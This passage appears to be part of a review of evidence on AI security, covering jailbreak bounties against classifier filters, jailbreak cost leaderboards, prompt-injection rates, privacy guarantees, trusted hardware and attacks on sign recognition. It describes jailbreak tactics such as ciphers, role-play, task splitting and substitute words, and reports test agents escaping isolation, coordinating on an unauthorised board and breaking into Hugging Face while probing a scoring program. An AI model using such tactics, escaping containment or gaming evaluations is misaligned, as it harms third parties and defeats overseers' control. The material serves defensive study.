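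One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged a reply, and did not count it against the filter. That is fair when judging the filter alone, but the error refutes any claim that users cannot get forbidden answers from the deployed system.

Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, objected to the goal of finding a universal jailbreak, arguing that one that works on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because someone without training needs correct answers to many questions in a row and can't tell which answers are wrong. If a process has ten steps and an attacker has an independent 60% chance of a full answer on each, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6%. But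 a partial jailbreak may be enough for an attacker who already knows some of the steps or can find them in a textbook.

### The version meant for real use

Sharma and colleagues then built a version that needed less computation and covered only chemical weapons. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points (19 conversations), which was not statistically significant. It needed 23.7% more computation than the unguarded model. It reduced the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

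The 3,000 hours and the 0.38 points in the paper's summary describe different systems. People had attacked only the version that refused 44% of traffic. When the paper appeared, the version with the 0.38-point figure had faced only automated tests.

Anthropic then gave the public a week in February 2025 to try to make a guarded Claude answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that shares the paper's title, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with a method that Anthropic considered borderline. Their methods included ciphers, role-play and harmless code words for chemicals. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total.

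Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. The company also left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have investigated suspicious accounts and fixed weaknesses. Both points are reasonable, but a real attacker would also have more than a week.

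### Successor versions

Further testing revealed two general weaknesses in the original design. Attackers could split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble. They could also get the model to answer in substitute words that made sense only alongside the question, which the output filter never saw. Such attacks can also make the model's answers less accurate, and so less useful to the attacker. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one such attack and to 32% under another.

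Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, replaced the input filter with an *exchange classifier*, which judges the reply together with the question. To save computation, they then added a lighter check that passes only suspicious conversations to the classifier. In the final version, this check is a *probe*, a simple formula applied to values that Claude computes anyway. They report the results of bounty testing for each version. They counted a jailbreak as "high-risk" if it drew answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's, and as universal if it drew answers to all eight.

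| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks | Computing cost of the filter (original = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design, input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 |

The gain in efficiency is large and well supported. In a trial on a month of real traffic, the final version flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this version adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the model.

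The gain in security is less certain because the counts are small. If the final version were exactly as weak as the two-stage one, testers would be expected to find 1.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none almost half the time. The three newer designs together had 8 high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the original, which is better evidence of an improvement. Even this comparison is rough, because the researchers changed the questions and the bounty terms between tests.

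Bounty participants found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Bounty participants stop when the prize no longer seems worth their time. The 1,736 hours of testing on the final version are therefore stronger evidence about attackers like the participants than about a determined team with its own software.

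### Government and independent testers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, attacks the models' safeguards in voluntary collaborations with developers. AISI reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

Since every system can be jailbroken, AISI compares how long its experts take to do it. For two leading systems released six months apart, it measured the time to find a universal jailbreak for questions about biological misuse. The first took 10 minutes because a publicly known method worked. The second took more than seven hours and required a new method. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

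The comparison covers only two systems, and biological misuse is among the best-defended areas. In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) of AISI reported that one test took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. He also found that a model's capability explains only about 10% of the variation in how well it resists jailbreaks. AISI attributes most of the difference to how much effort companies put into their safeguards. AISI's time measurements are based on whether the model complied, so they don't show that the answers were accurate or that a novice could use them.

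AISI has continued to find jailbreaks in 2026. In February, it announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI's experts also tested the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-step agentic tasks.

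FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, built a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreak techniques and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives the estimated monetary cost of finding a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
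| Grok 4.5 | $58 across all domains, $24 for cyberattacks |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, estimated above $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, estimated above $14,000 |

These figures fit the view that a defence should make an attack cost more than it earns, and they compare models under identical conditions. The low figures are convincing because FAR.AI actually found the jailbreaks, and some of the components came from public forums. The $14,000 figure is weaker evidence because it applies only to an attacker who uses this toolkit. FAR.AI notes that skilled attackers would find more universal jailbreaks, ten times as many for some models. AISI's experts adapt their attacks to each system, so their success against well-defended models does not contradict FAR.AI's result.

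### Prompt-injection rates in system cards

In a *system card*, a provider describes the tests it ran on a new model. Anthropic's cards report how often prompt injections succeed after a given number of attempts. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), a post on Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, quotes these figures from the card for Claude Opus 5.

| Model | Attacker succeeds on 1 attempt | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
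|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Not quoted | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Not quoted | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Not quoted | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Not quoted | 20.0% |

The number of attempts allowed affects the attack success rate more than the choice between some of these models does. In an earlier test by Gray Swan, the security firm that also ran this benchmark, a single strong attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that the rate rose to 33.6% after ten attempts and 63% after 100.

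If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, 100 attempts would succeed 99% of the time:

$$1 - (1 - 0.047)^{100} \approx 0.99$$

The measured 63% is much lower, so the attempts did not all have the same chance of success. Attacks probably almost always fail in some situations and succeed quickly in others. A company therefore can't calculate its risk over many attempts from the success rate of a single attempt, and its assistant may be easy to hijack in a few tasks even if the average rate is low.

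Results also depend on the model's task. VentureBeat, citing the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reports that no injection succeeded in 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, the success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% after 200 attempts, or 57.1% after 200 attempts with Anthropic's additional safeguards. For the later Opus 4.8, VentureBeat gives a success rate of 7.03% per attempt in coding, or 2.09% with safeguards, against an attack tool that adapts to the model. The rise from zero may reflect a stronger test rather than a weaker model.

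The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that prompt injection attacks on browser agents using Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real situations, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of situations where attacks succeed would be 2.3%. Real attackers will also look for situations outside the sample.

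Anthropic chose which tests to publish, and its own models lead the comparison in its card. That does not make the numbers wrong, and attack success rates at several attempt limits are much more useful than a single figure. But different providers' cards are hard to check against one another, and some providers omit such measurements. VentureBeat notes that jailbreak success against GPT-5.2 rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when Promptfoo, an outside tester, extended its attacks over several turns of conversation, and that OpenAI's card has no equivalent figure.

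### The case that real attackers use simple tactics

All these testers know that they are attacking a machine learning system and try hard to defeat it. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that criminals seldom do. They think attackers run a business and choose the cheapest method that works, which seldom means attacking the model's mathematics. This would explain why practitioners in the surveys worried more about ordinary security, and why that priority could be rational.

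The study's main evidence comes from a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that imitate a company to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector examined hundreds of thousands of pages and passed 9,174 to human analysts because it was unsure about them. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that an attacker might have altered to fool the detector. The tricks were crude. The attacker had changed the style of the company's name in 25 cases, the logo was blurry in 23, and the attacker had cropped the image in 20. Phishers have used such methods against text-recognition software for decades.

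Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they can't rule out that some of the 100 pages came from an optimised attack. A more serious limitation is that their sample contains only pages the detector couldn't classify confidently. A successful optimised attack would make the detector classify a page as harmless with high confidence, so the page would never have reached the analysts. The study shows that crude tricks are common and partly work, but not that sophisticated ones are rare.

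They also searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The search term "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" six. These low counts are only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because a keyword search misses incidents described in other words and victims may not notice evasion.

Their other two cases concern the effort an attack takes. At Facebook, the filter that judges a post's content is the last of four layers. Earlier layers check for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts and unusual patterns of activity, and a blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible. Laboratory attacks that refine a guess after every answer would therefore get little useful feedback. In a 2021 contest to disguise ten phishing pages from seven detectors, four teams got every page past every detector, using between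 320 and 9,982 queries. The two-person team that used 320 queries finished on day 42, while a contestant working alone used 608 and finished by day 12. Many researchers measure effort by counting queries, which would rank the slower of these two attacks as the easier one.

### Incidents in 2025

More recent incidents mostly fit the argument. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. They got round Claude's refusals without needing optimisation, by posing as a security firm testing its clients and by dividing the work into small tasks that looked harmless. This account relies on Anthropic's own records.

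Criminals can also attack the people who download models. Some common model file formats can contain code that runs when a user loads the file, so an attacker needs no knowledge of machine learning. In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) scanned more than 705,000 models from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, and found 91 malicious ones, or about one in 7,700. Unlike most incident figures, this one comes with the total number of models checked, but it includes only malicious files that the scanner recognised and does not measure how many people loaded them.

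In June 2025, the security firm Aim Security disclosed a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. An outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. If Copilot later read the email while answering a question, it could send internal information to the outsider without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that it had affected no customers. The disclosure shows that a widely used product was vulnerable despite a filter against injections, but not that criminals use such attacks, since researchers found this one by combining several weaknesses.

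### The break-in at Hugging Face

Apruzzese and colleagues' argument depends on labour being expensive, but AI agents can keep trying with little human labour. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment that was supposed to isolate them from outside systems and from one another. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, some of the agents broke into Hugging Face.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out and moved to contain them. By then the attack had been over for a week.

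OpenAI published a technical report in August, alongside an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

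The incident disproves the assumption that the environment was isolated. The usual threat models also don't cover it, because they assume the attacker is a customer, a thief or someone who writes a malicious web page, and here the organisation that ran the test also ran the attackers.

AISI has also published an incident report on an agent's unsanctioned behaviour during one of AISI's routine cyber evaluations. In October 2026, AISI described changes to the security of its tests and the work that remained. Estimating how often isolation fails would require the number of tests that organisations ran under similar conditions, and some assurance that they had looked for escapes even in tests that seemed uneventful.

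## Mathematical proofs and hardware guarantees

Bounty and red-team results depend on who took part and how long they tried. A few protections rely instead on a mathematical proof or on hardware, and the value of such a guarantee depends on what it covers.

### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy*, which SPARSE applied to individual embeddings, more often protects training data. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on its customers' support messages, including one from Anna. The method compares the dataset $D$, which contains Anna's message, with $D'$, which does not, and requires training to give similar results on both. Formally, a randomised procedure $M$ is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for all datasets that differ in one record and every set $S$ of possible results,

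$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\epsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

In differential privacy, $\epsilon$ limits how much more likely one person's record can make any result, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. DP-SGD, the usual training method, limits how much each example can contribute to each update of the model's weights and adds random noise to the combined contributions.

The definition directly limits membership inference. The share of members that an attacker correctly identifies is at most $e^{\epsilon}$ times the share of non-members the attacker wrongly labels as members, plus $\delta$ (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026, *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*). The table shows this limit, ignoring $\delta$.

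| $\epsilon$ | Factor $e^{\epsilon}$ | Most members an attacker can find with 0.1% false alarms | Highest certainty about Anna, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.74% | 88% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

At $\epsilon = 8$, the proof does not rule out an attacker who can identify almost every member with hardly any mistakes. The model may leak far less, because $\epsilon$ bounds the worst case, but the proof does not show this. NIST gives the example of a software vendor who promises that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in the data. No useful value of $\epsilon$ supports that promise. NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is meant to help organisations judge such claims.

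A small $\epsilon$ can also be misleading if the guarantee covers only a small unit of data. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google language model with one billion parameters, trained from the start with $\epsilon \le 2$ and $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. A long document fills several sequences, and the developers' sampling could include the same document up to seven times, with each copy counted separately. The simplest rule for a group of records multiplies $\epsilon$ by the number of records, which gives $\epsilon = 14$ and a factor of $e^{14} \approx 1.2$ million for seven copies. The guarantee is therefore much stronger for an email that appears once than for a famous book.

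VaultGemma's developers prompted it with the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages, and it never reproduced the next 50, even approximately. All the Gemma models trained without differential privacy had memorised some text. But VaultGemma scored 39% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, compared with 61% for an ordinary Gemma model of the same size. Its developers judged it as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier.

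### Planting records to measure leakage

An auditor can estimate how much a model actually leaks by planting invented records, called *canaries*, in its training data and then attacking the model. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, did this with a 12-billion-parameter model that they trained further on the Enron emails. They generated 6,000 canaries, put 3,000 into the training data, ten times each in the main experiment, and held back the other 3,000 for comparison. Each canary $c$ then received the score

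$$s(c) = \log \Pr(c \mid \text{model after training}) - \log \Pr(c \mid \text{model before training})$$

If the planted canaries score higher than the held-back ones, the model has retained something about the planted ones. The held-back canaries show how well an attacker would do by guessing, as shuffled embeddings do in an inversion experiment.

An auditor can turn a successful attack into a lower bound on $\epsilon$. Suppose an attack correctly flags 30% of the canaries planted in the training data and wrongly flags 5% of those left out. Ignoring $\delta$ and sampling error, $\epsilon$ must be at least $\ln(0.30/0.05) \approx 1.8$. This refutes a claim of $\epsilon = 1$ but not a claim of $\epsilon = 2$.

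Weak canaries make a leaky model look private. Mitchell and colleagues had a language model write canaries with unusually random word choices, which produced odd but mostly readable emails. On some models trained with differential privacy, these canaries leaked while none of the older kinds gave a significant signal. The researchers also trained a second model only on 100,000 emails written by a model that had seen the canaries, and the second model could complete some of them. Releasing synthetic data instead of the model therefore reduces leakage but does not prevent it.

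Most audits measure much less leakage than the proof allows. According to *UniAud* (2025), the best earlier audits of models with a proven $\epsilon$ of 4 found lower limits of about 1.3 with black-box access and 2.2 with white-box access. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports a lower limit of about 0.4 for image classifiers with a proven $\epsilon$ of 8. These audits don't show whether the models leak less than the worst case or the attacks were weak. Mitchell and colleagues therefore consider a clean audit necessary but often insufficient for calling a model private.

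### Filters that break a proven guarantee

The proof for DP-SGD covers the data that reach the training step, but developers usually filter the data first. Many remove near-duplicates, partly because models memorise repeated text more easily. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* that removing them can destroy the guarantee.

An attacker wants to know whether a certain picture is in a model's training data and can add pictures to that data. The attacker adds 256 pictures that a deduplication filter would count as duplicates of the target but not of one another. If the target is present, the filter removes the attacker's pictures, and if it is absent, they stay. One person's record therefore determines whether 256 others remain in the training data, and the attacker can test whether the finished model has learned them.

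| $\epsilon$ according to the proof | $\epsilon$ of the whole pipeline, at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 |
| 1.5 | 17 |
| 3 | 22 |

Debenedetti and colleagues point out that the proof and the code contained no errors. The proof covered the dataset after filtering, but the people in the data needed protection for the dataset as it was collected, before filtering.

Output filters can cause a similar problem. Some providers block any output that matches a passage of training data, which reduces copying. But if the filter blocks a passage that the model would otherwise have written, the attacker learns that the passage is in the training data. The researchers used this signal to estimate that the training data of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, ended in October 2021. In a simulation, they added 1,000 private keys, which are secret codes for logging in to servers, to the list that such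 a filter checks. They recovered about 90% of the keys, using roughly 340,000 queries on average. Differentially private training could not have protected the keys, because the model had never trained on them.

Researchers have seldom studied how protections at different layers of a hosted service work together. Of the 120 studies that Zhou and colleagues reviewed, only seven cover more than one layer, and none tests the protections in combination.

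### Certified defences

A *certified defence* comes with a proof that a whole class of attacks fails, provided the attacker stays within a stated limit. The review by Zhou and colleagues includes two certified defences for language models.

Erase-and-Check defends against jailbreaks that append a string of tokens to a forbidden request. A safety filter might flag the bare request but miss it once the string is added. Erase-and-Check runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to a limit $d$, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version. If the attacker appended at most $d$ tokens, one version is exactly the bare request, so the prompt is blocked whatever the string, as long as the filter flags that request.

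This takes $d$ extra filter runs per prompt, and each run might wrongly flag a harmless prompt. With $d = 20$ and a filter that wrongly flags 1% of texts, the system would block 19% of harmless prompts if the errors were independent. The real figure would be lower, because a filter usually makes the same mistake on nearly identical texts. More importantly, the proof covers only added text. The ciphers and role-play that beat Anthropic's public challenge don't have to include the bare request anywhere in the prompt.

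RobustRAG protects systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. Zhou and colleagues cite an attack, PoisonedRAG, that succeeded about 90% of the time by planting five texts per question among millions of documents. RobustRAG has the model answer from each retrieved passage separately and then combines the answers.

A majority vote illustrates how this limits the attacker. Suppose eight of ten passages give a refund period of 30 days and two give 14. An attacker who replaces two passages can turn 8–2 into 6–4 at worst, so the answer stays the same. An attacker who replaces three can force a tie. The guarantee holds only if the attacker controls few of the retrieved passages. In a system that retrieves five, PoisonedRAG's five texts could fill every place. The defense also requires running the model once per passage, and it makes questions that require combining facts from two passages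 harder to answer.

### Separating the plan from untrusted data

CaMeL, which Nasr and colleagues left out of their retests, protects an agent from prompt injection by how it divides the work. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes the design as having three parts.

1. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a program that lists the steps to carry out.
2. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and extracts information from it, such as a date or an amount. It can't use any tools.
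3. An interpreter runs the program, keeps track of where each piece of data came from, and checks a policy before every use of a tool.

Suppose a user asks the assistant to send the total from a supplier's invoice to the accounts department. The program fetches the invoice, has the quarantined model extract the total, and emails that total to accounts. An instruction hidden in the invoice to forward the whole inbox has no effect, because the program has no such step and the model that reads the invoice can't add one. If the task were to reply to an address given in the invoice, the attacker could change the address. In that case, the policy could forbid sending private data to any address that came from an untrusted document.

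The guarantee covers which actions the agent takes and where data may go. It does not ensure that the extracted information is correct, so a hidden instruction might still make the quarantined model report the wrong total. Someone also has to write the policies, and the interpreter will allow any harmful transfer the policies permit.

CaMeL can't perform tasks whose steps depend on untrusted content. If a user asks an assistant to do whatever a colleague's email requests, the privileged model would have to write the program before any model had read the email. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark and performed tasks about as well as an ordinary agent. A company whose assistants mainly work through emailed requests would probably see a much larger drop in task performance. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends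 writing the programs in a language designed for security, because some features of the restricted Python they use make it hard to prove where information can flow.

### Trusted hardware

None of these methods hides a customer's prompt from the provider. A *trusted execution environment* is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest, encrypting its memory with keys that the operating system and the cloud company's management software never hold. The hardware also signs a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, a process called *attestation*, so a customer can check what is running before sending any data.

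*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how this works for language models. Intel's TDX technology isolates the program on the main processor, and NVIDIA's confidential mode extends the protection to the GPU and encrypts the connection between the two. The GPU releases the keys for a session only after the attestation checks succeed. According to Zhou and colleagues, the protection slows NVIDIA's older Hopper GPUs by less than 7% for most language model queries, and hardly at all for larger models and longer texts. Customers need the provider's help to switch it on.

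*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's confidential computing technology, notes that attestation proves which code the machine loaded but not that the code is correct. Attestation still succeeds if the loaded program writes every prompt to an unencrypted log. A prompt cache shared between customers could also leak information through timing.

### Physical attacks on trusted hardware

In 2025, researchers published several attacks on this hardware. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which the attacker inserts a small device between a computer's memory modules and their slots. Both exploit memory encryption that always produces the same ciphertext for the same data at the same address. If a memory location holds either "yes" or "no", an observer sees only two ciphertexts there and can tell when the value changes. TEE.fail extracts secrets from such patterns. Battering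 RAM makes several addresses refer to the same place in memory. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) cites another attack from that year, WireTap, which broke the server version of Intel's SGX technology through the connection to memory.

Preventing these attacks requires changing the processor's encryption hardware. Intel's older SGX design for consumer computers resisted them because its encryption varied with every write.

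Whether the attacks refute a security claim depends on its threat model. The AMD guide excludes them because it assumes that whoever houses the machine will not physically tamper with it. In most clouds, the same company houses the machine and runs the management software, so the customer trusts the company with the hardware but not with the software. Intel's threat model is less clear. *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) assumes an attacker can probe the connection to memory, but states that TDX has no defence against a physical attack that restores old memory contents. Both threat models include a rogue administrator working remotely. The AMD guide's threat model does not support the broader claim that even the cloud company can't read the data.

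*TEE Anchor* notes that the attacker must install the device by hand, so machines in guarded data centres are harder to attack. But an attacker who extracts an attestation signing key from their own machine could forge reports for a fake environment and persuade customers to send their data there, without ever reaching a guarded machine.

### Computing on encrypted prompts

Cryptography can hide a prompt from the provider without relying on a chip manufacturer. In *secure multi-party computation*, several computers work on data that none of them can read. To hide the number 12, for example, the customer might send 700 to one computer, −350 to another and −338 to a third. Each number looks random on its own, but the three add up to 12. The computers can add hidden numbers without communicating, but to multiply them they must exchange messages, and a language model multiplies billions of numbers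 for every token.

PUMA was the first such system tested on a model with 7 billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues report that it needed about five minutes per token, so a reply of 200 tokens would take almost 17 hours. PUMA's security depends on all three of its computers following the protocol, though each may be used to extract information from the messages it receives. Competing companies might meet that condition, but three servers under one provider's control would offer little protection. Encryption would also stop the provider from screening prompts for dangerous requests, unless the provider ran its filters inside the same slow protocol.

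A provider can also use cryptography to prove that it ran the advertised model. Zhou and colleagues cite zkLLM, which produces such a proof in under 15 minutes for models of up to 13 billion parameters. That is too slow for every reply, but a provider could produce proofs for a few replies that customers picked at random.

### Whether the running system matches the proof

A proof protects a running system only if the system matches the proof's description of it. In differential privacy, researchers have found many mismatches.

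The proofs for DP-SGD usually assume that each training step picks its examples independently at random. Shuffling the data once and working through it in fixed-size batches is faster, so many developers do that but report the $\epsilon$ for random picking. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) audited this practice in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*. For a small image classifier with a claimed $\epsilon$ of 1.0, their attack showed that the true value was at least 3.46 with batches of 100 examples. With batches of 1,000, the attack showed only that it was at least 0.96, which is consistent with the claim. The gaps often appeared only with small batches and strong attackers, but differential privacy is supposed to hold against strong attackers.

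Cebere and colleagues looked for programming errors in 12 open-source libraries. They ran each algorithm on two datasets that differed in one record, using the same random numbers, and compared the values inside the program. They found 13 violations of the promised privacy. In one library, one setting reduced the noise to zero. Another library removed extreme values from the data but computed its result from the original data. Some errors were less serious, such as one in Opacus that revealed the size of the dataset, which matters mainly for small datasets. The researchers stopped at the first error in each algorithm, so there may be more.

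Less sensitive audits can miss violations of a claimed privacy guarantee. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) tested audits on models deliberately trained with too little noise for the claimed $\epsilon$ of 1.27. Its method detected the problem when the true $\epsilon$ was 1.57, but older methods failed to detect it even at 2.17.

Customers of a hosted service can't inspect its code in this way, but attestation could let them check that the provider runs code that others have inspected. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which processes AI requests from Apple devices, combines attestation with published copies of its server software.

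## Why research results and deployed systems differ

Researchers usually attack a model on their own computers, whereas a deployed model runs alongside other software that developers rarely describe. That software can make the deployed system harder or easier to attack than the published results suggest.

### Traffic signs and real cars

Many new cars use a camera to recognise traffic signs and show them on the dashboard. In a *hiding attack*, someone puts stickers on a sign so that the car does not detect it. In an *appearing attack*, someone puts up a poster that the car mistakes for a sign. Researchers had tried most of these attacks only on academic models.

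Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published hiding attacks on four popular cars. These attacks use stickers to keep a car from recognizing a sign. The researchers could not see the cars' software, so they used a *transfer attack*, designing the stickers against two public recognition models and trying them unchanged on the cars. They drove at 5 mph past STOP signs and 25 mph signs set up on the roof of a parking structure. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to show the sign when the driver needed it. The cars showed every unaltered sign.

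Only one of the cars recognised both kinds of sign, which left 30 combinations of attack, public model, car and sign. The researchers ran each combination three times.

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% (average) | 2 of 30 (6.7%) |

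FTE had by far the best published result, including a success on an unnamed commercial car, but it never worked in these tests. Errors in rebuilding the attacks are unlikely to explain the failure. None of the three groups had released its code, but the rebuilt attacks did about as well as the originals, or better, on the models they were designed against.

The 6.7% average also understates a serious weakness in one car. Both successful attacks were against its STOP sign detection, and both worked in all three runs. That car was easier to fool than the academic models.

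With only three runs per combination, three failures are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to 63%. The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That is probably too high for a minimum, because it counts all the sales of five brands, while they tested one model from each of four.

### How a car's memory affects the attacks

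To find out why so many attacks failed, Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. Once these cars detect a sign, they remember its type and location until they have passed it.

A hiding attack on one of these cars therefore has to work during the whole approach. Suppose the stickers fail in the far half of the approach and work perfectly in the near half. Earlier studies, which averaged over distance, would have reported a 50% success rate. But the attack would always fail, because the car detects the sign in the far half and remembers it. A fake sign that works only in the near half would also score 50%, but it would always succeed, because the car remembers the fake.

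Wang and colleagues turned this into a formula. Divide the approach into $m$ stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and let $f_j$ be the attack's success rate in stretch $j$. Then

$$P(\text{hiding}) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j \qquad\qquad P(\text{appearing}) = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - f_j)$$

With five stretches and a success rate of 50% in each, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and appearing 97%.

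The researchers then recalculated the success rates of the three hiding attacks on the models each was designed against. RP2 fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, SIB from 87.1% to 45.1% and FTE from 47.5% to 5.2%. SIB also has an appearing version, which reached 87.6% under the new formula. Fake signs may therefore be the greater danger to drivers, but Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the cars.

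The formula treats the stretches as independent. Stickers that fool a camera at 20 metres are probably more likely than average to fool it at 15, so hiding attacks may succeed more often than the formula predicts. Memory also can't fully explain the cars' results, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks the researchers tried on it, and the one car that failed had it. Differences between the cars' software and the public models probably mattered at least as much. The low speed also helped the cars. From 50 metres away, a car has about 22 seconds to detect the sign once at 5 mph, but less than four seconds at 30 mph.

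### Attacks that only seemed to work

In the car study, the attacks worked on the academic models but mostly failed elsewhere. Membership inference attacks often appeared to succeed for reasons unrelated to the model.

To test a membership inference attack, researchers need texts from the model's training data (members) and texts that were not in it (non-members). Most providers keep their training data secret, so researchers had to assemble both groups afterwards. WikiMIA, a widely used test set, uses Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 as members and pages about events from 2023 onwards as non-members. An attack can separate the groups by the dates in the texts, without any information from the model.

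*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) describes simple programs that look for dates or telltale words and never query a model. On eight published test sets, these programs did better than the best published attack. The table shows the share of training-set members found on four of the sets.

| Test set | False alarms allowed | Best published attack | Blind program |
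|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Gutenberg (books) | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| arXiv (research papers one month apart) | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The difference on the last set is too small to matter, but the attack is supposed to learn something from the model that a blind program can't know, and the results don't show that it did. In *SoK*, a review of these attacks, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) ran a similar check on six test sets assembled after the models' release and found strong differences between members and non-members in all six.

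A fair test of membership inference attacks needs a model whose training data is public and was split at random. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) used Pythia, a family of open models trained on a public collection called the Pile, which has a separate test portion. The paper measured how often each of five attacks ranked a random training text above a random test text, where guessing gives 50%. The best result on program code was about 72%. On all other kinds of text, no attack got above 60%, and most were within a few points of 50%.

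Duan and colleagues offer two explanations. The model trains on most of its text only about once, so it retains little of any one document. Documents also overlap. On average, about a third of the seven-word sequences in a Wikipedia page that was not in the training data still appear somewhere in that data, so it is unclear what it means to say the model has never seen the page.

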